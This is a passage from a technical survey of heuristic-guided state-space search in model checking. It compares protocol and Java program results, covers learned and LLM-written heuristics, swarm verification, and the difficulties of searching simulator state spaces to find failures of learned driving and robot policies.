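The second heuristic favours frequent switching between threads, since many concurrency errors need an order of steps that ordinary testing rarely produces. The checker records which threads have run along the path. It penalises a state for each earlier appearance of the thread that has just run, by an amount that depends on how far back the appearance was and how many threads are alive. In the printer protocol, strict alternation between A and B produces the six-step violation, so a search that rewarded alternation would move towards it without any information about the counter.

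These values are not distances, and none is admissible. They can also depend on the path to a state or on the search so far, so the same state may get different values at different times.

Results from an earlier run can also guide the search. Groce and Visser used Java PathFinder to check software from a NASA spacecraft for races, in which threads access the same variable in an uncontrolled order. They then favoured the threads involved in a race, which led the search to a deadlock. Programmers can also mark code they consider suspicious or write their own heuristic.

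### Scoring the chance of an attack

A model checker for security protocols looks for attacks by an intruder who can intercept messages and compose new ones from what they have learned. Nizamani and Tuosto (2009), in *Heuristic Methods for Security Protocols*, argue that distance to an attack state is hard to use here because nobody can describe that state in advance. Their weights express how likely a state is to lead to an attack, so higher values are better.

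Their example is the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to confirm each other's identity. The initiator A sends the responder B a *nonce*, a fresh secret number, encrypted so that only B can read it. B returns it with its own nonce, and A sends B's nonce back. The property to check is that for every initiator there is some responder such that each has received the other's nonce.

Participants join the run before exchanging any messages, and the weights depend only on who joins. A claim about every initiator (A) can fail only if there is an initiator, so the first A to join adds a point. The claim that a suitable responder (B) exists is easiest to break if there is no responder, so after the first A, another A adds a point and a B adds none. In general, the method processes the property's "for every" and "for some" from left to right, moving past each one when a participant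 of the required kind has joined. It gives each state the highest total still available from that state.

With two participants, there are four possible orders of joining.

| First to join | Second to join | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | −∞ |

The search tries two initiators first and finds a violation. Both initiators start a session with the intruder, who answers each with the other's nonce instead of a responder's. Both complete the protocol without any responder taking part, so the property fails. But both had chosen the intruder as their partner, so nobody impersonated an honest responder. The weights steer the search toward runs that violate the formula as written, which are not necessarily the most dangerous runs.

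The search never explores the case of two responders. Nizamani and Tuosto prove that if a state has weight −∞, every state reachable from it satisfies the property. In the basic case, the property begins "for every A", no A has joined, and nobody else can join. The property then holds because there is no A to violate it, and later messages cannot change that. The same is true of an earlier state if every possible join leads to such a case. The proof assumes that everyone joins before the first message, which an earlier result about their model allows.

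Nizamani and Tuosto had not yet implemented the heuristic and estimated its savings by hand. The estimates assume that every case leads to about the same number of states. For Needham-Schroeder, removing one of the four cases suggested a saving of about a quarter. Their second example was KSL, a protocol for repeated authentication whose property begins "for every B, for every A". There the heuristic removes two of four cases with two participants, and two of eight with three. Each additional participant doubles the number of cases but leaves the number of removable ones unchanged, so the proportion removed halves and the pruning helps least where the state space is largest.

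### Estimates from data and language models

Instead of designing a formula by hand, a programmer can train a neural network to predict the distance. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes how to do this without examples of solved problems. For each training state *s*, the program computes a target value:

*h*′(*s*) = 0 if *s* is a goal; otherwise *h*′(*s*) = the minimum of *c*(*s*, *a*) + *h*(*s*′) over all actions *a*,

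where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of the action, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and *h*(*s*′) is the estimate from an older copy of the network. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's prediction and this target. Goals have the value 0, and repeated updates spread correct distances outwards from them. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the result is admissible.

Another approach is to learn the search order directly. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) builds on a method for constructing a controller that keeps a system within its specification. The learner chooses which transition to expand next and receives a reward of −1 for each expansion until the program determines whether a controller can succeed from the initial state. It therefore learns to finish in as few expansions as possible, whether or not its choices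 correspond to distances.

Language models can also write heuristics as ordinary programs. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), they write Python functions that guide greedy best-first search. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) adds a validator that tests whether the function can lead a planner to the goal by always moving to a better state. If it cannot, the language model receives the state where the function failed, along with the function's values for that state and its successors, and writes a new version. This repeats until the function works on every training task. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by language models with proofs that they are admissible.

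These results come from planning, which is close to model checking because a planner searches for a goal state the way a checker searches for a bad one. Hoffmann and colleagues describe how the organizers of the 2004 planning competition converted protocols written in SPIN's language into planning tasks. In practice, though, a planning heuristic can be tested on many related tasks with known solutions, whereas an engineer often has only one version of a new protocol and doesn't know where its errors are.

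Some direct evidence comes from hardware. *Bounded model checking* encodes all runs up to a given length as a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any of them violates the property. In *Beyond Flat Netlist* (2026), a neural network trained on circuits determines which part of the search space the solver tries first. On 40 randomly chosen circuits, the average solving time fell about 25%, from 255.03 to 191.11 seconds, and the guided solver finished some cases on which the ordinary one timed out. The plotted comparison excludes the network's running time, which could cancel the gain on easy circuits.

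Other recent work uses learning to help with proofs. *LeGend* (2026) predicts useful lemmas for hardware model checking, and *CIll* (2026) has a language model propose invariants, which are statements true in every reachable state. These lemmas and invariants can shorten a proof of correctness, but they do not rank states by how close each one is to an error.

### What the checker has to be able to read

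The hand-designed estimates for protocols and programs require access to the model's text or structure. The formula rules use the property's parts and a map of each process's positions, and counting active processes requires the guards. Abstractions and the planning heuristic require the conditions and effects of every step. Groce and Visser's heuristics need to identify branches and threads. DeepXube's training procedure needs only a way to generate states and their successors, the cost of each step, and a test for the goal.

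## How much has guidance helped on protocols and programs?

Edelkamp, Lluch Lafuente and Leue tested HSF-SPIN on faulty models of protocols and other small systems. They ran guided and unguided searches for the same errors and recorded how many states each stored. Guidance cut that number by a factor of almost 200 in the best of the cases below and raised it by a factor of more than 140 in the worst.

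| Model | States stored without guidance | States stored with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone system | 148,049 (SPIN, depth-first) | 781 (greedy), 6,654 (A\*) |
| 16 dining philosophers | out of memory (SPIN) | 259 (A\*) |
| Elevator | 38,662 (breadth-first) | 38,598 (A\*) |
| GIOP, deadlock | 218 (depth-first) | 31,066 (A\*) |

On the telephone model, guidance also made the trail much shorter. SPIN's trail had 2,765 steps, because depth-first search follows one path as far as it can and leaves every detour in the trail. Greedy search found a trail of 83 steps, and A\* found one of 81. A\* stored more than eight times as many states as greedy search, which is not worth doing for a trail two steps shorter if someone only wants to understand the bug.

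The dining philosophers problem suits a heuristic well. With 16 philosophers, both deadlock estimates described earlier can take 17 values, and the estimate falls at almost every step if neighbours pick up their left forks in turn. Even a search that went straight to the deadlock would store the alternatives it passed, up to 16 at each step, so a search that stored 259 states in total can have made only a few wrong turns.

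In the elevator model, the estimate was always 0, 1 or 2. If A\* returns a trail of *L* steps, every state within *L* − 3 steps of the start has a score (steps so far plus the estimate) of at most *L* − 1, so A\* must expand it before stopping. The heuristic can therefore save work only in the last few layers of the search, and here it saved 64 states, or 0.2%.

GIOP is a protocol that lets programs on different computers call each other. Since depth-first search stored only 218 states, its trail has fewer than 218 steps, and the search must have reached the deadlock with little backtracking. Many paths through this model probably end in deadlock, so a search that goes deep soon finds one. A\* must first check the shallower states in case one offers a shorter trail, and a coarse estimate rules out few of them.

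### Plateaus and local minima

The elevator's estimate failed because it hardly varied. An estimate can also vary widely and still misdirect the search. The documentation of ProB, a model checker for specifications in the formal language B, gives a small example. A robot arm has to stack six blocks in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, with a on top. At the start, c is on a, a is on b, and the other three are on the table. The heuristic is the number of blocks resting on the wrong block minus the number resting on the right one, so lower is better and the goal has the value −5.

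| Move in the guided search | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 0 |
| c onto d | −2 |
| e onto f | −3 |
| c onto the table | −2 |
| d onto e | −3 |
| c onto d | −4 |
| a onto the table | −3 |
| b onto c | −4 |
| a onto b | −5 |

Putting c onto d looks like the best opening move because c belongs on d, but d still has to move onto e, so the arm must take c off again. After the second move, the search is in a *local minimum*, a state where every possible next move makes the value worse. It reaches another after the fifth move, when c sits correctly on b but b has to move. The shortest solution has six moves and avoids the first minimum by stacking e and d before c.

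A local minimum slows best-first search but doesn't stop it, because the open list still holds the states the search passed over. If the only way out leads through a state with the value 5, greedy search first expands every state it can reach with a value of 4 or less. Ten two-valued variables that have no effect on the error can turn one such state into 1,024. A plateau also slows the search, which may have to expand all of it before finding the edge. The worst case is a state that has a low value but can't lead to a violation, like the printer-protocol states in which one process has already set the flag.

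In the blocks example the traps are shallow, and the heuristic still helps. With it, ProB analysed 12 states in 80 milliseconds. Breadth-first search took 3.3 seconds to find the six-move solution, and depth-first search took 120 milliseconds but returned a trace of 48 steps.

There are several remedies for deeper traps:

- *Random tie-breaking* chooses at random among states with equal values. It prevents the search from crossing every plateau in the same fixed order, but does nothing about a local minimum.
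- *Occasional random expansion* takes a random state from the open list every so often, say one time in ten, instead of the best one. This wastes at most about a tenth of the expansions and gives every waiting state some chance, however bad its value.
- *Preference for novelty* rewards states that differ from those already seen, as branch counting does.

The protocol checker CMC also used a search that favoured new protocol behaviour and rare state changes, and it found four errors in the Linux implementation of TCP/IP. Its developers did not report how much each preference contributed, as Dwyer, Person and Elbaum point out in *Controlling Factors in Evaluating Path-sensitive Error Detection Techniques*.

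### Results on Java programs

Groce and Visser compared many searches on the Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 during a 1999 experiment and deadlocked in flight. In some of them, the checker threw away the worst state whenever the open list grew past a fixed size, called the queue limit.

| Search | Queue limit | States | Trail length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | – | out of memory | – |
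| Depth-first, at most 500 steps deep | – | 116,071 | 500 |
| Greedy, most blocked threads | none | 7,537 | 158 |
| Greedy, most blocked threads | 5, 40 or 160 | out of memory | – |
| Greedy, frequent thread switches | none | out of memory | – |
| Greedy, frequent thread switches | 5 | 38,449 | 913 |
| Greedy, suspected threads first | 5 | 3,632 | 121 |

A limit of five states made one heuristic work and stopped another from working, and an engineer could not have predicted either result from the program's text. The last search did best and was the only one that still worked when Groce and Visser made the irrelevant part of the program eight times as large. But the table does not include the three minutes that the race-detection run took to identify those threads.

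On the dining philosophers problem, counting blocked threads was a much worse guide to deadlock than a thread-switching heuristic that takes no account of deadlocks. With eight philosophers and a queue limit of five, counting blocked threads found a deadlock after 891,177 states, with a trail of 78,353 steps. The thread-switching heuristic needed 1,719 states and returned a trail of 66 steps, and it still worked with up to 64 philosophers. Java PathFinder normally counts each line of code as a step, so the number of blocked threads probably stays the same for many steps at a time, creating large plateaus.

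The unguided baseline varied almost as much. On DEOS, the aircraft operating system, depth-first search found the error after 8,481 states when Groce and Visser limited it to 4,000 steps, and after 392,479 states when they limited it to 500. Branch counting needed 2,701 states, so guidance reduced the number by a factor of 3 or 145, depending on the limit. Its advantage in trail length varied less. The trail had 136 steps with branch counting, compared with 3,997 for depth-first search at the higher limit and 455 at the lower.

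### How much was the order of the threads?

Depth-first search also depends on which thread the checker tries first when several can move, though few papers mention this. The rule varies between checkers. SPIN starts with the process that comes first in the source file, and Murphi with the last. Java PathFinder follows the order in which the program creates its threads, while Bogor, another checker for Java, follows the order in which the program starts them. The rule doesn't matter for a complete search, but in the twelve-state graph worked through earlier, one order took ten expansions and another took four.

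Dwyer and colleagues measured the effect of search order on 16 faulty Java programs. They ran Java PathFinder's depth-first search once with the default order and 500 times with random orders, for up to an hour each. On AllocateVector, the default order explored more than 20 million states without finding the error, while all 500 random orders found it, after an average of 133,908 states and a minimum of 43. The default order did better on a readers-and-writers program, where it found the error after 3.1 million states and fewer than half of the random orders found it at all. The default order failed on six of the 16 programs, and on each of those at least 8% of the random orders succeeded.

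They then checked published claims about eight of these programs. For each program, they took the smallest reported improvement, which is the easiest to beat, applied it to the default order's state count, and counted how many unguided random orders needed fewer states. For eight dining philosophers, the heuristic that counts blocked threads had reportedly cut the search to 3.4% of its original size. The default order needed 1,652 states, so the heuristic would have needed about 56. The average random order needed 38. On this program and two others, more than 86% of the random orders beat the heuristic's calculated state count, although for one of those two the smallest reported improvement was zero. On four more programs, between 7% and 40% did. Only on DEOS was the published gain larger than any that a change of order could produce.

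The techniques may still have been useful. Dwyer and colleagues used a newer version of Java PathFinder than the original studies, with better methods for merging equivalent states, and they carried over the old ratios without repeating the experiments. But a comparison with a single default search order can't separate the heuristic's effect from luck. HSF-SPIN's comparisons with depth-first search have the same weakness, whichever method they favor, because the 148,049 states on the telephone model and the 218 on GIOP each come from one order.

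The choice of test programs adds to the problem. Dwyer and colleagues estimated each program's *path error density*, the percentage of random runs that hit the error. For the dining philosophers it was 100%. Searches found errors in high-density programs quickly, whatever the number of threads, so such programs are of little use for evaluating a heuristic. The team recommended testing on low-density programs and using checkers whose default order the user can change. Dwyer presented the findings at the 2006 seminar on directed model checking. In his abstract, included in *06172 Abstracts Collection* (Edelkamp, Leue and Visser, 2007), he hoped the findings would make researchers "think twice" about how they design evaluations.

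### Randomising the guided search

The default order still affects a guided search, because many states have equal heuristic values and the order decides between them. In *Generating Counter-examples through Randomized Guided Search*, Rungta and Mercer gave each state a random number and used it only to break ties in heuristic value. Shuffling each state's successors had not been enough, because the open list still broke ties between states from different parts of the graph in its own way.

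They ran the randomised version 100 times on each model, with an hour for each run. On RaxExtended, a small Java program based on the Remote Agent, every run found the error, after 20,774 states on average. Greedy search in the default order generated 1,225,743. On a program called Reorder, no randomised run succeeded. And on a model of a barbershop, which they checked with a different tool, randomising made things worse under all three heuristics they tried:

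| Heuristic | Default order, states | Random ties, average states | Random runs that found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSM | 492,166 | 785,698 | 59% |
| EFSM | 17,537 | 816,848 | 65% |
| E-FCA | 814 | 1,692 | 100% |

All three estimate the distance to the error from the program's control flow. With the last one, the order in which ties were broken made a twofold difference, compared with almost 50-fold for EFSM. A heuristic that separates states well produces fewer ties, so their order matters less.

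Rungta and Mercer also compared guided and unguided search with random choices in both, a comparison needed because of Dwyer's results. They chose programs on which random depth-first search performs poorly.

| Program | Heuristic | Random depth-first, runs successful | Random guided, runs successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProdCons | chosen threads first | 67% | 87% |
| TwoStage | chosen threads first | 41% | 73% |
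| WrongLock | chosen threads first | 28% | 81% |
| Reorder | chosen threads first | 0% | 34% |
| Clean | most blocked threads | 96% | 0% |
| Piper | most blocked threads | 96% | 0% |
| Piper, in the other tool | E-FCA | 7% | 100% |

Guidance can help a good deal compared with a fair baseline, but it can also turn a search that nearly always succeeds into one that never does. The two Piper rows suggest that the heuristic matters at least as much as the program. In all the guided Java PathFinder runs, Rungta and Mercer capped the open list at 100,000 states to keep the search from running out of memory within 10 to 30 minutes. They acknowledge that this cap may discard the path to the bug.

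*Complementarity of Error Detection Techniques* (Pelánek, Rosecký and Moravec, 2008) gives the broadest comparison. It tested nine searches, programmed in one framework, on 54 models, most of them too large to store in full. The two most successful were search guided by the formula for the error, with the same translation rules as HSF-SPIN, and repeated bit-state hashing with a growing array. Only the guided search both succeeded often and usually returned a short trail, but it had the advantage that every model came with a stated target. No search was best on every model, and the searches tended to fail on different models. The paper concludes that looking for the best technique is a mistake, and that engineers should run several different ones side by side.

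### Many small searches instead of one large one

*Swarm Verification Techniques*, by Holzmann, Joshi and Groce, took this idea furthest. Swarm verification runs many small searches in parallel, none of which uses a heuristic. Each search uses bit-state hashing with little memory, and the searches differ in their hash functions, their random choices or the direction in which they go through the processes.

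Holzmann and colleagues used a test model in which eight processes set the bits of a 32-bit number in any order, which gives more than four billion states. They hid 100 random target values among these states. Storing every state would take over 300 GB. One ordinary run with 32 MB found four targets, and 16 runs with different hash settings found 24 in total. When the runs also chose their steps at random, finding all 100 took 81 runs. With half the memory per run, it took 236.

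A hundred runs cover more than one run of the same size, so a model of an experimental network design called fleet offers a more telling comparison. The model has a known error that an engineer can trigger by hand in about 350 steps. A single bit-state search with 32 GB ran for 34 days, explored more than 100 billion states and missed the error. Sets of 100 small runs found it readily. The largest set, with 32 MB per run, covered close to eight billion states in 41 minutes on 100 processors, or less than three days of processor time in total. It found the error with less computation and far fewer states because its runs did not all start by exhausting the same region.

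Holzmann and colleagues didn't compare swarms with guided search, and the two can be combined. Rungta and Mercer's randomised searches are independent, so a cluster can run them all at once. Groce and Visser had already suggested running thousands of searches with different heuristic settings, since they couldn't predict which would work. Later work has concentrated on speed. *Swarm Model Checking on the GPU* introduces Grapple, which runs the members of a swarm on a graphics processor.

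### Guided search in model checkers

ProB has offered guided search since version 1.5.1. The user writes the heuristic as a definition in the model, and the checker expands the state with the lowest value first. Another setting gives each state a random priority, and a third computes the priority from the state's contents so that the search is repeatable. By default, ProB mixes depth-first and breadth-first search with some randomness. The versions of Java PathFinder in the experiments above included Groce and Visser's heuristics and let users add their own. SPIN has supported randomised search since version 5.2. Its companion tool Swarm takes the memory per run, the number of processors and the time available, and writes a script that starts the searches.

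## How does the state space of a learned policy differ from that of a protocol model?

In a protocol model, states recur often and are easy to store and resume. Most of these advantages disappear when a neural network acts in a simulator, and each loss affects a different part of the search.

Suppose a trained neural network drives a car behind another vehicle on a straight road for ten seconds, with both starting at 25 metres per second. Every half second, the lead vehicle's acceleration is set to −2, 0 or +2 m/s², and the network then sets its own car's acceleration from the gap and the two speeds. A collision is the only failure state. The lead vehicle's acceleration is set 20 times, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible episodes.

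### States that almost never recur

The lead vehicle's state space, taken alone, is much like that of a protocol model. If the vehicle accelerates, brakes, brakes and accelerates again, it ends up 50 metres further on at 25 m/s, exactly as it would after two seconds of steady driving. Its speed is always a whole number of metres per second and its position a multiple of 0.25 metres. After ten seconds, the 3.5 billion sequences lead to at most 16,421 combinations of speed and position, so duplicate detection would discard nearly all the sequences.

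The following car, however, rarely ends up in exactly the same state in two episodes. While the lead vehicle sped up and slowed down, the network received different gaps in each episode and chose slightly different accelerations. After two seconds, the car may be doing 25.0131 m/s in one episode and 25.0127 m/s in another, and a hash table treats these as different states. The closed list then takes up memory and almost never removes anything, so the search explores a tree with 5.2 billion states below the root. Even that tree is simplified, because it includes only three accelerations for the lead vehicle. A real driver can also brake at 1.3 m/s², and the search misses any collision that needs a value between the three.

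The usual remedy is to divide the state space into *cells* and treat all states in a cell as the same. In the example, the program could divide the gap, up to 100 metres, into 1-metre intervals and the car's speed, up to 45 m/s, into 1 m/s intervals. With the lead vehicle's 41 possible speeds, that gives 184,500 cells at each moment, or about 3.7 million over the 20 steps. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which searches through the states of a video game, suggests merging states that differ only in the time elapsed. Here that would reduce the number of cells by a factor of 20, but the search should then keep the earlier of two merged states, because it leaves more time for a crash.

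Cells can merge states that lead to different outcomes. Suppose the lead vehicle holds 20 m/s and the following car can brake at 6 m/s². If the car is doing 29.0 m/s with a gap of 7.9 metres, it needs 6.75 metres of the gap to slow to the lead vehicle's speed, so it can avoid a collision. At 29.9 m/s with a gap of 7.0 metres, it needs 8.2 metres and will crash whatever the network does. Both states lie in the same cell. If the search reaches the 29.0 m/s state first, it discards the 29.9 m/s state and misses the collision.

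This is the same kind of mistake as a collision in bit-state hashing. It can make the search miss a failure, but it can't produce a false one as long as the program keeps a real state for each cell and continues from that state. A program that stores only the cells and the links between them can also report false failures, because it may join a step from one state to a step from another state in the same cell. Smaller cells make both mistakes rarer, but halving the intervals for the gap and both speeds multiplies the number of cells by eight. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven angular speeds, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ cells.

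### A network has no guards to read

A hand-written controller for the car might contain a guard such as "brake when the gap is below 30 metres", which a checker could use in its estimates. Mazouni and colleagues describe the logic of a neural network as learned rather than coded.

Anyone with access to the network can still inspect its weights. Suppose it has one hidden layer of 64 units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the three inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Even this tiny network can divide the possible inputs into as many as 43,745 regions, each with its own linear formula for the acceleration. These formulas are a kind of program text, but none of them corresponds to a position such as "about to brake". *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) treats the policy as a black box partly because tests that look inside a network with millions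 of parameters can become overwhelming.

The search can therefore no longer use any estimate that relied on positions in a program or on the conditions for taking a step. It can still use the description of the fail state and measure the gap between the vehicles, though a small gap is harmless if the network is about to brake. Any better estimate has to come from the simulated world, from earlier runs or from numbers that the network computes.

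### Small differences, different actions

Many policies use a network to score each action in a short list, then take the action with the highest score. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² or hold its speed, and the two scores cross at a gap of 20 metres. It brakes at a gap of 19.995 metres but not at 20.005 metres. Half a second later, two states that were a centimetre apart differ by 3 m/s in speed and about three-quarters of a metre in position.

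The difference between the two cars may fade. The car that held its speed will have a smaller gap at its next decision and may brake then, and a good policy brings both cars back to the same following distance. Shortly before a collision there is no time for this correction, so the assumption behind cells, that similar states have similar futures, is least reliable where it matters most to the search. Protocols have sudden changes too, since a flag of 0 and a flag of 1 lead to different behaviour, but a model checker never treats the two as alike.

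Mazouni and colleagues describe a method that can map where a small network's decisions change. It keeps splitting the input ranges until only one action can have the highest score in each piece. The method needs the network's weights but no model of the environment. It could plausibly work for a car with three inputs, but a policy that receives camera images has thousands of inputs to split.

A physics engine can also make the state jump. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated episode in which a robot placed a can in a basket and the physics engine, PhysX, wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall. PhysX pushed the two apart in a single four-millisecond step, raising the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 m/s. When the researchers placed the can at 300 nearby positions with no robot present, PhysX threw it out of the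 basket in 91% of them and left it in or near the basket in the rest.

### Possible and probable come apart

A protocol's designer will usually repair an error that takes six steps to reach, even if the processes rarely run in the order that causes it. In traffic, the probability of a sequence matters more. Suppose that at each step the lead vehicle holds its speed with a probability of 90%, and brakes or accelerates with a probability of 5% each. One collision happens after the vehicle brakes four times in a row. Another happens after ten steps, in which it brakes twice and holds its speed eight times. The ten-step sequence is about 170 times as likely as the four-step one.

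| Sequence | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brake four times | 4 | 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006 |
| Brake twice, hold speed eight times | 10 | 0.05² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.001 |

A\* returns the first because it is shorter, although the second is about 170 times as likely. This part of the search is easy to fix by making each step cost −log *p*, where *p* is the step's probability. The path with the lowest total cost is then also the most probable one. The heuristic must estimate the remaining cost in the same units, so it can no longer be a count of steps. Finding the most probable path does not give the overall probability of a collision, because many different paths contribute to it.

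A search also has to be able to make the environment's choices. In the car example, the tester can simply set the lead vehicle's acceleration. Many simulators draw such values internally, and the program can only repeat a step and hope to see every outcome. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for the number of repetitions:

repetitions = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of the rarest outcome and *c* the desired confidence of seeing it. For *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, the answer is 22. For the lead vehicle's 5% chance of braking, it is 45, so a single expansion would take 45 simulator steps instead of three. The confidence applies to one outcome in one state. A search that needs to see the vehicle brake four times in a row would succeed with a probability of only 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

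### What a saved state has to contain

To resume a path, best-first search must restore the simulator to the exact state it was in when the search left that path. The next step depends on more than the positions and speeds of the two vehicles.

| What to save | In the car example |
|---|---|
| Physics | positions and speeds, forces at the tyres, the solver's starting guess for the next step |
| Low-level controllers | the accumulated error in the loop that turns a requested acceleration into throttle |
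| The policy's memory | earlier observations, a recurrent network's internal values, actions planned but not yet carried out |
| Random numbers | the state of every generator used by traffic, sensors and policy |
| The test program | the time since the lead vehicle's last choice, values that the collision check reads |

Li, Yan and colleagues (*FailPoint-X*, 2026) did most of this for a simulated robot arm. Their policy, π0.5, receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. They saved states from the middle of failing episodes and restarted nine versions of the policy from them. To restore a state, they put back the layout of the scene, loaded the recorded state into the physics engine MuJoCo, and rebuilt the gripper controller's internal state from all the earlier actions in the episode. Before each of 10,368 restarts, they compared the restored MuJoCo state with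 the recorded one, and the two always matched exactly.

They also emptied the policy's queue of planned actions and its record of past observations. This suited their purpose of comparing several policies in the same physical situation, but a search that resumes an old episode needs to keep both. π0.5 plans ten actions at a time, enough for half a second, and executes them all before processing new images. If a program restored an episode after the fourth action with an empty queue, the policy would process new images immediately, whereas in the original episode it would have executed the remaining six actions first.

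The policy's random numbers also affect what happens after a saved state. Li and colleagues ran the original policy three times, with different random seeds, from each of 384 saved states. From 80 of them, it completed the task in some runs and failed in others. A search that saved the full physics state but not the seed could record either result for any of those 80 states.

Some physics engines cannot restore a state exactly. In PhysX, Zhou and colleagues found that once bodies touch, a restored run drifts from the original by millimetres to centimetres. They therefore replay every episode from the beginning with the recorded motor commands, which reproduces it bit for bit. To achieve this, they had to account for details of three benchmarks' code. One set a door's position between physics steps, another overwrote the solver's starting guess, and a third based its success check on how far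 the gripper had been commanded to open.

Replay gives the search the right states but takes more simulation steps. To expand a state 15 steps into the car's episode, a program that can restore the state simulates three steps, one for each choice. A program that has to replay simulates 3 × 16 = 48 steps, although it doesn't need to call the network for the first 15 steps of each run because it already has the actions.

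### Identical runs with different results

Replay works only if the simulator produces the same result each time. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs). In each simulator, a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide. They fixed the random seeds, ran 16 identical copies in parallel, and repeated the whole run ten times. The table gives the average distance, in centimetres, that the cubes in one outcome would have to move to match another.

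| Simulator | Between copies in one run | Between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 |

These numbers come from one scene on one computer, and other scenes could produce a different ranking, but they show that a search has to treat the simulators differently. In Genesis or MJX, it could treat a step as a function of the saved state. In Isaac Lab, what follows a state may depend on which parallel copy the program loads it into, so the state would have to include the copy's number. In Madrona and MuJoCo Warp, no saved record guarantees that the simulation will continue the same way.

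The cause is mostly rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. *PhysLDM* (2026), which deals with soft objects such as a falling tennis racket, points out that rounding alone would be harmless. It becomes a problem when chaotic motion amplifies tiny differences into visibly different outcomes. A policy that switches between actions can amplify them too.

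Repeating a test in a simulator doesn't always give the same result. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between repeated tests with the same initial conditions and events in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were *flaky*, meaning that the same test sometimes passed and sometimes failed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose identical tests can end differently because of the physics engine, the timing of the neural network or delays in messages between programs.

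Even an exact copy of the state may not be enough to reproduce an episode. When Li and colleagues re-ran three of their episodes to produce pictures, two ended as before, at the same step. The third had originally stopped at step 371 with a physics fault, but the re-run continued to step 1,200 without one, even though it started from the same saved state, with the same seed and on the same model of GPU.

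This adds a branch that the search neither chooses nor records, so a path assembled from saved states may describe an episode that never happens from start to finish. Before reporting a collision, the program should replay the whole sequence from the initial state, several times if the simulator is unreliable, and report how often the collision occurs.

Careful programming can at least make a simulator's random numbers reproducible. *ReForge* (2026), which trains programs that choose the quality of streamed video, uses random draws that do not depend on the order in which the simulator makes them. It ran 50 environments in parallel on a GPU and then one after another on a CPU, and every episode gave identical results. The same design would suit best-first search, which visits states in an order that no ordinary episode follows.

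### What a step costs

A model checker can generate many thousands of protocol states per second. If one simulator step, including a call to the network, takes 0.1 seconds, the 148,049 states that SPIN stored for the telephone system would take about four hours, and greedy search's 781 would take 78 seconds. Reducing the number of states can therefore make a search practical for a policy even when it would save little time on a protocol.

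The assumed 0.1 seconds per control step is realistic for a robot policy that works from images. Li and colleagues report 314 hours of running time for 14,868 episodes, or about 76 seconds each. If every episode had run to its maximum length, each step would have taken almost 0.05 seconds. Many episodes ended earlier, so the average time per step was longer.

If each step takes 0.1 seconds to simulate, running all 3.5 billion car-following episodes from the beginning would take about 220 years. Saving states lets episodes share their opening steps, which cuts the total to 5.2 billion steps, or 17 years. Merging states into the 3.7 million cells described above cuts it further, to at most 11 million steps, or 13 days. Merging gives the larger proportional reduction, but it can make the search miss collisions.

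Parallel hardware helps less than its speed suggests. *ReForge*'s simulator takes about 3.4 milliseconds per step for any number of environments up to 65,536, so the GPU must run about a thousand at once to match a single processor core. Best-first search expands one state at a time, which in the car example means simulating three steps. To keep a GPU busy, it would have to expand the best thousand states at once, including many it would otherwise never expand. The published speeds also leave out much of the work. Genesis simulated 11 million robot-arm steps per second in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the arms moved at random and the tests produced no images.

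### Finite models, where states do recur

If the policy acts in a small finite model instead, a search can check every reachable state. Suppose the model itself rounds every gap and speed in the car example to a whole number, keeps the lead vehicle within its 41 speeds, and sets no time limit. The model then has at most 184,500 states, the same as the number of cells before. Merging runs that reach the same state now loses nothing, because they have the same future. An ordinary graph search calls the network once per state, and at a millisecond per call it finishes in about three minutes. If it finds no collision, there is none in the model, though the continuous simulator may still contain one that the rounding removed.

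The search can treat the network as a black box, but someone still has to write a model of the environment. One example is a method for checking policies on Racetrack, a simplified driving problem in which a car must reach a goal without hitting the walls. Mazouni and colleagues note that the method only queries the network for actions but requires an executable formal model of the track.

An example by Schmalz and Jain shows how much depends on remembering states. They analysed TarjanSafe, a depth-first algorithm that decides whether any policy is certain to avoid failure from a given state. It marks a state as safe only after exploring its whole group of mutually reachable states. Schmalz and Jain constructed a model with *d* layers and 2*d* + 2 states, all in one such group, so TarjanSafe follows all 2^*d* paths. With 20 layers, it explores more than a million paths through 42 states.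 A search of the car's episodes repeats work in much the same way when it fails to recognize states it has seen before.

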